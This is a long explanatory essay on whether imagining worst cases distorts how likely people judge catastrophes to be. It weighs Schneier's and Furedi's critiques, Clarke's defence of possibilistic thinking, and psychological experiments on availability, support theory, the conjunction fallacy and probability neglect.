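# Does worst-case thinking distort judgments about the probability of catastrophe?

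## What the charge against worst-case thinking says

The American security technologist Bruce Schneier, a critic of worst-case thinking, defines it as responding to a danger by imagining the worst that could happen and then acting as though it will. Its defenders usually mean something milder, such as taking bad outcomes seriously even when they are unlikely.

Security professionals, engineers and emergency planners have to ask how badly things could go. Critics suspect that this distorts their judgment of how likely things are to go badly. The suspicion matters most for disasters that are rare or have never happened, because there are few past events against which to check a vivid imagination. Schneier had terrorism in mind, in the years after September 2001. Artificial intelligence is a newer case, because some people who warn that AI systems could cause a catastrophe argue as a security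 professional would, from the ways a system could fail.

### Schneier's four reasons

Schneier (2010) opened *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, an opinion piece for CNN, with a conference panel whose moderator had asked several cybersecurity leaders for their nightmare scenarios. They named large attacks on communications, the power grid and the financial system, combined with a physical attack. Schneier told the conference that afternoon that his own nightmare was that people would keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. He defined worst-case thinking as "imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were a certainty", and gave four reasons why it leads to bad decisions.

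Schneier wrote that worst-case thinking counts only half of the costs and benefits. Every decision has both, and a person who looks only at what might go wrong never compares them. It also requires whoever proposes an action to prove that the worst case is impossible, which nobody can do. People can use it to support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant could melt down, but without the plant the country might run short of power and slide into anarchy. Planes that fly near volcanic ash from Iceland might crash, but if they stay on the ground, organs will arrive too late for transplant operations. Finally, it substitutes imagination for missing knowledge. Schneier's example is Donald Rumsfeld, the former American defence secretary, who said that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Schneier thought ignorance should make people doubtful, but here it had become a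 reason to act.

Some of these reasons overlap, and some apply more widely than others. Carlo Graziani, commenting on the blog version of *Worst-Case Thinking*, said that counting half of the costs and being able to support anything are the same fault. He was nearly right. Anyone can argue for or against the power plant by describing the worst outcome of one option and leaving out the worst outcome of the other. But a person who compared the worst outcomes of every option and picked the least bad would get a definite answer (decision theorists call this rule maximin). So the complaint that worst-case thinking can support any position applies only when people use worst cases selectively.

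Near the end of the essay, Schneier says that whoever proposes a change should have to justify it over the status quo, which sounds much like the burden of proof he has just rejected. The two passages are consistent only if "justify" means showing that the benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks. People can meet that standard, but they can't prove that something is impossible.

### A charge about action and a charge about belief

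Schneier defines worst-case thinking as a way of acting, in which a person behaves as if the disaster were certain. Elsewhere in the same essay he criticizes its effect on belief, saying that it "gives the rare much more credence than it deserves". He doesn't point out that these are different charges, and the difference is easy to miss, even on rereading.

Misjudging how likely a disaster is and choosing bad precautions are separate mistakes. Another of Schneier's readers gave the example of a householder who thinks a fire very unlikely but still buys insurance and teaches the family how to get out, and contrasted this with the absurd alternative of banning every flame and furnace within fifty feet of the house. The householder who insures has no false belief about the risk, and one who bans the furnace may not have one either. He may just be bad at weighing a precaution's drawbacks against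 its benefits. A nervous flyer, on the other hand, may think a crash far likelier than it is and board the plane anyway. Evidence for one charge is therefore not evidence for the other. Psychologists can test by experiment whether picturing a disaster makes people think it more probable, but whether a precaution is sensible at a given probability depends on what it protects and what people must give up for it.

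Schneier's earlier column, *How Science Fiction Writers Can Help, or Hurt, Homeland Security* (2009), states the belief charge more fully. It discusses a day on which the US Department of Homeland Security had science-fiction writers think up terrorist attacks. Schneier argued that spending too much time on such scenarios leads people to overestimate the risk, because they judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can bring an instance to mind or picture it. In his account, planners asked for threats name the serious ones first. If pressed for more, they turn to far-fetched ones, which people remember because they came last and are the most vivid.

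In the four experiments that prompted Schneier's column, Magne Jørgensen found that more risk analysis could make software engineers more optimistic about their projects, the opposite of the effect Schneier described. Schneier explained the difference by the order in which ideas arrive. Engineers start with severe risks and finish with manageable ones, so the last thing in their minds is mild, while people inventing terrorist plots finish with the outlandish. This conjecture is reasonable and testable, but the column offers no experiment on terrorism scenarios to support it. Schneier still thought scenario brainstorming could produce new insights, but he objected to relying on it too much. Direct experiments on imagination and judged probability do exist, and they are far more relevant than the software study to the charge that worst-case thinking distorts beliefs.

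### Movie plots and possibilistic thinking

By 2010 Schneier had been complaining for at least five years about a related problem, which he called movie-plot threats. These are fears of one very specific attack, such as crop dusters spreading anthrax or terrorists with scuba gear. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) argued that defending against a particular plot works only if the defender guesses right. A government that spends billions on protecting subways has wasted the money if the attackers bomb a bus. He favored spending on intelligence work and emergency response, which help whatever the plot is. He also saw why officials would keep protecting specific targets instead. After an attack on a chemical plant, the public will ask why nobody protected chemical plants and won't accept "we didn't know the target" as an answer.

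This complaint is more about detail than severity. Over a decade, an attack on some crowded place in a large country may be fairly likely, but an attack on a particular stadium by a particular method is not. A vivid story about the specific case can make people feel the same way about the general one.

In 2006 Schneier ran a contest for the best movie-plot threat, which he described in *The Scariest Terror Threat of All* (2006). Entrants had to assume an attacker with 20 to 30 unskilled people, about $500,000, and the aim of causing terror and lasting economic damage. These assumptions form a small threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they can do and what they want. The post drew 782 comments by the end of the month. Tom Grant won with a plan to destroy the Grand Coulee Dam using aircraft full of explosives, so that most of the other dams on the Columbia River would fail after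 it and the West Coast would lose its power grid for months. Some people wrote in to accuse Schneier of helping terrorists. He answered that the many entries proved how easy plots are to think up, and that the hard part is carrying them out. The entries do prove that plots are easy to think up, but showing that they are hard to carry out would take evidence about real attackers, which a contest can't supply.

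Schneier's 2010 essay also relies on long quotations from Frank Furedi, a sociologist at the University of Kent. Furedi's *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009) described a shift from asking how likely each outcome is (probabilistic thinking) to reasoning from what could happen without attaching probabilities (possibilistic thinking). He worried that in a fearful culture "what can possibly go wrong is equated with what is likely to happen". He found possibilistic thinking among environmental campaigners and also among the governments that invaded Iraq. Those governments' best-known version of it was the "one percent doctrine", which called for responding to a one percent chance of catastrophe as if it were a certainty.

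Furedi's longest example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. A Wall Street economist warned of famine in the United States, a Pentagon consultant would not rule out social collapse, and by Furedi's account the world spent hundreds of billions of dollars. He treats the episode as a costly delusion, but does not examine the obvious rival explanation, that little happened because programmers had fixed the software. Most of his other evidence is statements by politicians, activists and academics. These are enough to document a way of talking, but not to measure how often it displaced an actual calculation. Furedi himself notes that appeals to risk assessment still played an important part in policy-making.

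Furedi and Schneier both tie worst-case thinking to the precautionary principle, though somewhat loosely. In the wording Furedi takes from the scholars Jessica Stern and Jonathan Wiener, the principle is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious or irreversible risks. Someone can accept that and still estimate probabilities and count costs. Furedi's own gloss is stronger, that people should act to protect the environment even with no evidence of harm. Schneier calls worst-case thinking an "extension" of the principle, and treating harm as certain does go much further than the principle. On these definitions, Stirling (2016), a researcher on the politics of science and technology, has a point when he complains that critics often condemn precaution as arbitrary or irrational while paying little attention to the form it takes in a given setting.

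### The same author in praise of imagining failure

Two years before the CNN essay, Schneier (2008) wrote what looks like its opposite, *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*. In it, he recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box held no ants, only a card to send off for them. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to anyone he named.

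Schneier used the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how a system can be made to fail, especially by someone who wants it to. Good security people cannot walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. Engineers mostly think about how to make things work, and Schneier blamed the lack of a security mindset for insecure voting machines, medical devices and internet protocols. He wanted everyone to learn to think this way.

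Schneier tells people to imagine failures all the time, but also says that imagining failures drives them nuts. An example in the 2008 column shows how he can hold both views. A student in a security course at the University of Washington had collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving only her last name. She wrote a blog post on how a thief could use this, then asked whether such lax security might still make sense for the dealership. Schneier says the answer depends on things like liability and insurance. The security mindset is enough to notice the weakness, but deciding whether to fix it requires knowing about car dealerships and weighing the costs and benefits. *Does Risk Management Make Sense?*, Schneier's essay from October 2008, describes risk management as just this cost-benefit tradeoff, which is part of any security decision. On this account, the worst-case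 thinker notices the weakness but doesn't weigh the costs and benefits of fixing it.

That makes the two essays consistent, but it does not show that people can keep the two steps apart. Schneier says his fellow professionals "just can't help it", and a year later he argued that long practice in imagining attacks inflates estimates of risk. If he is right, the mindset he recommends also leads people to overestimate risk, and those who have it most strongly should overestimate the most. Schneier does not consider this possibility in the 2008 column.

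### Estimates, rules for action and design assumptions

Separating three things people do with a possible bad outcome resolves much of the disagreement. They estimate its probability, they choose a rule for acting on that estimate, and when they design something, they may deliberately assume the outcome will happen so that the design can withstand it.

Take a shop with $50,000 of stock behind its back door. (The figures are invented.) The probability of an event is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it is, and suppose the probability that a skilled lock-picker will empty the shop in a given year is 0.001, one chance in a thousand. A better lock would keep him out and costs $200 a year. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability:

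$50,000 × 0.001 = $50 a year.

An owner who goes by expected loss keeps the old lock, since she would be paying $200 to save $50. A second owner, who has no insurance or savings and would be ruined by one such theft, buys the new lock because the dollar figure understates how bad losing everything would be for him. A third owner acts as if the burglary were certain, so she considers any lock that costs less than $50,000 a year worth buying. Only the third is doing what Schneier complains of, but she has not misjudged the probability, since she puts it at one in a thousand, as the other two do.

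The locksmith who designed the better lock assumed an intruder with professional tools, an hour alone and a copy of her drawings. She did not expect most doors to face such an intruder, but she could not know which ones would, and a lock that holds against an expert will usually hold against an amateur. A worst-case standard like hers requires a design to survive the worst case considered, whatever its probability, and contains no forecast.

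If the shopkeeper reads "resists an expert for one hour" on the box and concludes that expert burglars must be common, that treats an assumption as an estimate without any added evidence. If the locksmith reaches the same conclusion after twenty years of picturing intruders, she is an example of the belief charge. But nobody can tell from a heavy lock alone whether its maker or owner overestimates how common expert burglars are.

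Pessimistic assumptions also have costs. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that building codes draw on data from past earthquakes, and that a code requiring every structure in the United States to withstand the greatest imaginable shaking would make building unaffordable in most of the country. Someone has to decide how bad a case the design should survive, and that decision usually brings probability and cost back into consideration.

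### Clarke's defence of possibilities

Before Schneier wrote, Clarke (2005) had already made a considered case for the other side in *Worst Cases*, arguing that people should do more worst-case thinking. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University who studies disasters, does not want to abolish probabilities. He objects that over the past couple of centuries people have come to treat them as the only rational way to think about danger, and that officials hide behind them. Modern societies put up tall buildings, keep spent nuclear fuel in cooling pools and build cities on exposed coasts, so a rare event can now do more harm than it once could. In an interview about the book, Clarke said that air passengers know both that a crash is extremely unlikely and what happens if the plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and that it is reasonable to worry about both. People who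 buy life insurance do not expect to die today, and nobody calls them irrational. In a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, he says that his approach emphasizes consequences without ignoring likelihood, and that it needs conceptual tools to discipline it.

Clarke's examples are good, but they mostly defend a rule for action. The insurance company prices the policy from death rates, and the customer can accept those rates and still want the cover. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, was in Clarke's words "predictable and predicted", so officials neglected a probability they had, and a probabilistic thinker would object just as strongly. Clarke's book also sometimes runs into the movie-plot problem. The *Short Cuts* column in the London Review of Books cited his advice to think of nursing homes as excellent terrorist targets, and asked how many other priorities would have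 to be shelved while everyone prepared for the worst. This is Schneier's objection about half-counted costs, which a list of possible targets doesn't answer.

Clarke has a stronger argument, which Schneier does not answer in his 2010 essay. Large disasters are too few, and too unlike one another, to give a meaningful distribution for estimating the chance of the next one. Schneier laments that society can no longer calculate probabilities. One of his readers replied that for nearly unique events there is often nothing to calculate from, and that a made-up distribution is worse than admitted ignorance. The reader had in mind the formulas banks used to price mortgage derivatives before the crash. The shopkeeper can look up burglary figures, but the probability of a disaster with no precedent has to be estimated by someone with little to go on except the ways they can imagine it happening.

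## How imagining a disaster changes its judged probability

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether picturing an event makes people think it more likely, and it often does. Detailed lists of the ways something could happen tend to have the same effect on both experts and students. But several experiments have not found this effect, and a few have found the reverse. People also tend to leave out of their estimates any danger that nobody has named.

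### Availability and imaginability

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe someone who judges the danger of an expedition by imagining emergencies that the party isn't equipped to handle. If he pictures many of them vividly, the trip can look extremely dangerous, although a disaster that is easy to imagine need not be likely. Conversely, he may grossly underestimate the risk if some dangers are hard to conceive of or don't come to mind.

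Both errors come from judging probability by how easily examples come to mind, the habit Schneier blamed in his 2009 column. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic and thought it generally useful, because people remember common things more easily than rare ones and imagine likely events more easily than unlikely ones. It misleads when examples come to mind easily for some reason other than frequency. A driver who passes an overturned car will think accidents more likely for a while, though the roads are no more dangerous than before.

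Unlike in the case of the overturned car, the expedition's planner has no memories to consult and has to make up examples. Tversky and Kahneman called the resulting errors biases of imaginability, and demonstrated them by asking people to estimate how many different committees of two, and how many of eight, a group of ten people can form. Both answers are 45, since every committee of two leaves out a group of eight. But small committees are much easier to imagine, and the median guess was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight.

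The committee problem shows that ease of construction can mislead people badly, but it doesn't involve anything people fear, and the expedition was an illustration rather than an experiment. Other psychologists had to test whether imagining a real event changes what people expect.

### Experiments on imagined events

For *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won a championship. Those who imagined a good season more often predicted an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ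 in their predictions of the team's win-loss record. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the event they imagined, but this made no further difference, and Carroll concluded that being able to picture an outcome was enough to change expectations.

This early evidence was limited. Carroll compared students who had imagined opposite outcomes, so the gap between them doesn't show how far either group had moved from what it would otherwise have believed. And if imagining a good season had firmly raised the students' opinion of the team, they would probably have predicted more wins.

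Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) had people imagine events that could happen to them personally. Those who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. About 47 percent of homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of those who had only heard about its benefits. This difference is large, and behavior is harder to fake than a rating. But the homeowners may have subscribed because imagining cable television made it more appealing, not because they misjudged a probability.

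The most informative of these early studies, *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985), found that imagining an event does not always make it seem more likely. Students read about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some read of symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others of vaguer ones, such as an inflamed liver and a sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read the description, those who also imagined having the easily pictured illness thought themselves more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine the vaguer one thought themselves less likely to. People seem to take difficulty in imagining an event as a sign that it is unlikely.

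How easily people can imagine examples affects their judgments of rare events too. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004) describes two experiments in which mock jurors read murder cases where the defendant claimed that an incriminating DNA match was a coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes a study that bears on Schneier's worry about planners who are pressed for more and more plots. Rothman and Schwarz asked people to recall either three things they did that raised their risk of heart disease, which was easy, or eight, which was hard. People with no family history of heart disease felt less vulnerable after recalling eight than after recalling three, presumably because they took the difficulty of finishing the list as evidence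 that they were safe. People with a family history went by the number of risks instead and felt more vulnerable after the longer list. So pressing a planner for more plots might raise or lower his estimate, depending on how personally he takes the task and how hard he finds it, though someone who thinks up attacks for a living will probably find it easy.

### Why imagining might raise estimates

The psychologist Derek Koehler offered an explanation other than ease in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), which reviewed experiments where people imagined or explained a possibility and then grew more confident of it. He argued that the task makes people temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it accounts for what they know, and that while doing this they look for different information and neglect the alternatives. On his account, any task that requires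 people to treat a hypothesis as true should have this effect, whether or not it calls up a vivid picture. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) made the broader claim that merely specifying an outcome makes people think it more likely, and that the bias is especially strong when they have to imagine or explain the outcome first.

Koehler's account should worry security professionals more than the one based on ease of imagining. A security review often begins by supposing that an attacker is already inside the network or has stolen an employee's password, and the reviewer then works out what would follow. Koehler thought a very similar procedure would raise confidence in a hypothesis.

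His account also suggests that assuming the opposite for a while could reduce the effect of these tasks. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman, who call that effect the explanation bias, found in 1995 that people showed less of it after also explaining a different plausible outcome. A reviewer who has imagined how the break-in succeeds could also imagine how it fails. Imagining only the bad outcome repeatedly may strengthen the effect. *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events* notes that a bad experience can come to seem more plausible when people simulate it again and again.

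### Tests that found no effect

Koehler's narrative review describes studies without pooling their results, and it predates the practice of registering hypotheses before collecting data. Two later experiments registered their hypotheses, and neither found the results we would expect from the older work.

One of them concerned terrorism, Schneier's subject. In *A Terrible Future*, Bø and Wolff (2019) randomly assigned 277 people in Bergen, Norway, to four groups. One group imagined being in a restaurant on a future holiday abroad, hearing explosions and gunfire nearby, and living through what came next. A second group imagined the same scene as something that could have happened on a past trip. A third group thought in general terms about three examples of attacks that could happen abroad, and a control group did nothing beforehand. Everyone then rated the risk of six kinds of attack abroad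 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Bø and Wolff expected the highest risk ratings from the people who had imagined themselves in the future attack, but that group averaged 2.67, against 2.64 in the control group. The vividness of their thoughts made no visible difference to their ratings, although they had followed the instructions, since they reported far more vivid thoughts than the people who had considered attacks in general.

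The people who had thought of three examples had the highest average, 3.05. This may be weak evidence for Schneier's view, since naming several possible attacks is closer to what the science-fiction writers did for the Department of Homeland Security than picturing one terrible dinner is. The evidence is weak because the differences among the four groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), and nobody had predicted this pattern.

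The null result has limits. The participants rated "risk", which combines how likely an attack is with how bad it would be, and people often judge risk mostly by how bad the outcome would be (psychologists call this probability neglect). Bø and Wolff suggested that news coverage had already made terrorist attacks so vivid that imagining one added nothing. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation from the published averages, imagining an attack could have raised ratings by up to about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale.

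In *I Can See Clearly Now*, Bø and Wolff (2020) followed up the idea about news coverage with a less vivid hazard. They had 170 students either imagine personal episodes, such as driving into a flooded road, or think in general terms about how floods and extreme temperatures might become more frequent. Imagining a personal episode again had no effect. But this is poor evidence about probability, because the students rated how risky it would be *if* they experienced more floods, which assumes the floods happen. Many students also had little room to give higher ratings, since their ratings for climate change as a whole averaged about 6.5 out of 7.

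In a pilot study for the same paper, Bø and Wolff surveyed 840 tourists in Bergen. Those who found the consequences of a climate hazard easier to imagine also tended to think it more likely. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the answers. The direction of influence is unclear, since people may find an event easy to imagine because they already expect it.

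Other recent work does link imagining to perceived risk. In *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception* (2016), 105 volunteers read about five risky situations, such as ignoring a persistent medical problem. Half imagined and wrote down three bad consequences of each, while the others did arithmetic. The paper attributes the link between mental images and perceived risk to negative feelings and stress. This explanation differs from ease of imagining, and it suggests that how frightening an image is matters more than how clear it is.

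A higher estimate is not always a worse one. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 research in which psychologists gave people facts about the COVID-19 pandemic and asked them to imagine its consequences, and found that their perception of the risk improved. Whether imagining a danger distorts a person's judgment depends partly on their earlier estimate, since someone who underestimates the danger may need help picturing it.

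### Support theory

A planner who lists ways for a system to fail is doing something different from picturing a single scene. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler proposed a mathematical account of such lists, which they called support theory. Their starting point was that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different numbers. If A and B are two descriptions that can't both be true, the judged probability of A is

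P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Tversky and Koehler then assumed that replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities, which they called unpacking, either increases its support or leaves it unchanged. A list can remind people of causes they had forgotten, and it can make the ones they remembered more salient.

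Suppose a hospital manager has to judge whether the patient-records system will fail for a full day at some point next year. (The numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter.) When she thinks simply of "system failure", the evidence that comes to mind has a strength of 20, and the evidence for "no failure" has a strength of 80. Her judged probability of failure is

20 / (20 + 80) = 0.20.

A consultant then asks her about a failure through loss of power, a software fault, a criminal attack, a mistake by staff, or any other cause. Considered one by one, these have support of 8, 12, 10, 8 and 5, which makes 43. Now her judged probability is

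43 / (43 + 80) = 0.35.

The consultant has told her nothing about the system that she didn't already know, yet her estimate has risen by three quarters. If he had also unpacked "no failure" by mentioning the backup generator, the maintenance contract and the staff who watch the servers at night, its support might have risen from 80 to 120. Her estimate would then be 43 / 163, or about 0.26. The same arithmetic applies to any one-sided list of failures, including lists of the ways artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe.

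The formula doesn't determine which of the three answers is right. Tversky and Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen American death was from natural causes, and the average answer was 58 percent. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73 percent. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32 percent to 53 percent when students judged accidents, homicides and other unnatural causes separately. More than nine in ten American deaths are from natural causes, so judging the causes separately made the estimate for natural deaths more accurate and the estimate for unnatural deaths, which was already far too high, less accurate.

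Steven Sloman and colleagues showed in 2004 that unpacking can also lower estimates. People judged death from "disease" about as probable as death from heart disease, cancer, stroke or any other disease, but they judged death from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease less probable than death from "disease". This contradicts support theory, which predicts that a longer description of the same deaths will have at least as much support. Unusual examples probably draw attention away from the common ones, and adding "any other disease" doesn't restore it.

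If the hospital consultant had asked about a failure caused by a flood, a solar storm, a vengeful janitor or anything else, the manager might have answered 0.15. Movie-plot threats are atypical almost by definition, so a list of them could make terrorism as a whole seem less likely, at least when people give a single number for the whole list. If they judge each plot separately and someone adds up the answers, the total may still be too high. Schneier doesn't distinguish the two cases in his column.

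### Detailed scenarios and the people who should know better

Unpacking describes the same event at greater length, while each detail added to a movie plot narrows the event. The probability that two things both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. Judging the combination to be more likely is what Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy.

In July 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Some judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. Their average estimate was 0.14 percent. Others judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations, and their average was 0.47 percent. A suspension for any reason has to be at least as likely as one that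 follows an invasion, but the invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break.

Each analyst saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Both average estimates were below half of one percent, but the average for the detailed version was more than three times as high. When a disaster is severe enough to justify precautions at a fraction of a percent, a factor of three can determine whether to take them, though someone who cares only whether the event is likely or unlikely could ignore it. Tversky and Kahneman also found that, in some problems, people made the error far less often when asked how many out of a hundred fitted a description. That wording helps less with a superpower crisis, because there aren't a hundred such crises to count.

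Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) followed the predictions of 284 political experts over many years. Tetlock used a distinction from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to divide the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust all of them a little. The foxes made better forecasts. Tetlock also had some of the experts consider detailed stories about the possible futures of countries such as Canada, where Quebec's secession was then a concern. Many planners recommend these scenario exercises to open people's minds.

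The exercises made experts take more futures seriously, but they raised their estimates for so many that the probabilities added up to well over one, which is impossible when only one of the futures can happen. The foxes were more affected than the hedgehogs. They saw some merit in each story and raised their estimates for all of them, while a hedgehog who was sure that Quebec would never secede could dismiss a story in which it did. When Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to look back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, those who went through the various ways it could have turned violent also gave a violent ending a higher probability.

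In Tetlock's exercises, the scenarios misled the better forecasters more, which is evidence against the idea that open-mindedness protects against worst-case thinking. However, people can detect this error by adding up their probabilities. If an expert's probabilities for alternative futures add up to 1.6, she knows that some of them are too high, even if she doesn't know which.

### Missing causes

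Tversky and Kahneman expected the opposite error for complicated systems, where people would underestimate the chance of failure. A nuclear reactor will malfunction if any essential component fails, but people tend to start from the small chance that a single component fails and not adjust far enough upward. If a plant has 100 essential parts, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all of them survive the year is 0.999^100, or about 0.905. The chance that at least one fails is therefore nearly one in ten, much higher than most people would guess from "one in a thousand".

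Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing causes in a fault tree, a diagram that branches from a failure into its possible causes. The tree showed why a car might not start. One group saw branches for the battery, starter, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble, vandalism and "all other problems", and assigned about 8 percent of failures to the last branch. Another group saw a tree without the starter, ignition and vandalism branches. Those causes now belonged under "all other problems", which should have risen to about 47 percent by the first group's figures but rose to only about 14 percent. Experienced car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

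The fault-tree result and support theory both imply that people assign too much probability to causes on a list and too little to causes left off it. A long list of possible attacks may therefore make the listed attacks seem too likely and still leave the estimated total too low, because the list omits the way the system eventually fails. This is the strongest argument in the psychological literature for the security mindset, since people with that habit are good at finding missing causes. The mechanics' results suggest that professional experience alone may not be enough to find them.

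### More risk analysis and more optimism

More risk analysis can make software engineers more optimistic, an even less expected result that prompted Schneier's 2009 column. In *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism of and Over-Confidence*, Jørgensen (2010) observed that software professionals usually underestimate how much work a project will take and are too sure of their estimates. Managers ask for risk analysis partly to correct this. Jørgensen suspected that it sometimes makes both problems worse, and his four experiments supported him. He thought it mattered how engineers combined risk analysis with estimating, and did not conclude that they should stop looking for risks.

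Schneier's column, which discussed an earlier version of the study, included two explanations besides the ease of recalling the last and mildest risks. One was that people underestimate risks they feel in control of. An engineer who has spent an hour on a project's risks may feel more in control of them. The other was the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge an experience largely by how it ends. In one experiment, people held their hands in cold water for a minute, then repeated this with an extra half-minute during which the water slowly warmed. Most preferred the longer version, although it involved more discomfort. Similarly, a list of risks that ends with mild ones may seem less bad overall.

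Schneier expected the reverse for terrorism, partly because people inventing plots would feel less and less in control. He added that the length of the list would inflate estimates, so planners who heard 137 threats would raise their estimate of the number of threats even if they found 137 absurd. Tversky and Kahneman had shown that arbitrary numbers can have this effect. People's median guess for the share of African countries in the United Nations was 25 percent after a wheel of fortune stopped at 10 and 45 percent after it stopped at 65.

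Each step is plausible, but Schneier extrapolated his conclusion about terrorism from software projects rather than testing it. Bø and Wolff's experiment ten years later came closer to a test and didn't support him, but it measured perceived risk and had people imagine one attack instead of inventing dozens. His assumption about control is also uncertain. Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) found in *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies* that people with many symptoms of depression rated their personal goals as more controllable after imagining specific episodes. Personal goals are very different from terrorist attacks, but the result is a reason not to assume that imagining the future leaves people feeling helpless.

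### Trained adversarial thinkers

None of these researchers set out to recruit people whose job is to attack or defend systems. Their participants were students, homeowners, tourists, mock jurors, forecasters, political experts, mechanics and software professionals. So these experiments did not directly test how the security mindset affects judgments of probability. Schneier's suggestion that practice in imagining attacks inflates risk estimates is an inference from other groups.

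It is reasonable in some respects to infer that worst-case thinking raises security professionals' probability estimates. They imagine failures often and easily, and they routinely assume for the sake of argument that an attack has succeeded, both of which have raised other people's estimates. The forecasters in Istanbul were swayed by a good story despite their expertise. Tetlock's foxes, who may be the closest match to people who can always find another way to attack a system, were more easily influenced by scenarios than his hedgehogs. But the other professionals erred in the opposite direction. The mechanics gave too little weight to causes missing from the diagram, and the software engineers grew more optimistic the more risks they listed.

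Security professionals also differ from all these groups in what they learn on the job. Some see hundreds of flaws that nobody exploits, which ought to make them calmer about the next one. Others are called in only after a break-in and may come to think that every flaw leads to one. If a survey found security professionals more worried than the public, we couldn't tell from that result whether their training had worried them, whether worried people choose the work, or whether they know more.

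To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers could ask a large group of penetration testers (people companies hire to break into their systems) to estimate the chance that each of several hundred firms will suffer a serious breach within a year. Half of the testers, chosen at random, would first list as many ways to break into each firm as they could. If their estimates were higher than the other half's, imagining attacks would have raised them. After a year, the researchers could count the breaches to see which half's estimates were more accurate.

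## How people weigh a rare disaster whose probability they know

Someone can know exactly how likely a disaster is and still give that probability too much or too little weight. The third shopkeeper in the lock example put the chance of a burglary at one in a thousand, then spent as if it were certain. Psychologists have found milder versions of her mistake among people who read about a frightening outcome. They have also found people giving a risk too little weight when they learn about it by taking it repeatedly, usually without harm.

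### The price of avoiding a shock

Law professor Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on how bad an outcome would be and give little attention to how likely it is. He took his clearest evidence from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). That study asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to name the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people named the most they would pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. Each person considered only one probability.

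| Outcome to avoid | Median price at a 1% chance | Median price at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth about $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about ten cents, but people offered 70 times that. People facing a cash loss also overpaid to avoid a 1 percent chance of it, when the expected loss was 20 cents. But the amount they offered rose eighteenfold as the probability rose, while the shock group's offer rose by less than half.

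Fear may not be the whole explanation. It is easy to multiply $20 by 1 percent, but a shock has no price, and people who don't know how much avoiding it is worth to them may offer a few dollars whatever its probability.

People also have trouble with small probabilities when they aren't frightened. Sunstein cites a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered about the same insurance premium on average for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Each person saw only one of these figures, and few of us know what one in a million means without something to compare it with. But comparison doesn't fully solve the problem. In another study, people would pay only 20 percent more to reduce their risk of serious injury by three times as much.

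Sunstein tried to separate the effect of emotion from this general difficulty by asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either one in a million or one in 100,000, and half the students read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. Under standard theory, people should pay at least ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. With the plain description, the average offer rose from about $71 for the smaller risk to $194 for the larger. With the gruesome one, it rose from about $133 to $241, a smaller proportional increase, as Sunstein had predicted. But the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that people respond too little to differences between small probabilities than that emotion makes them respond even less.

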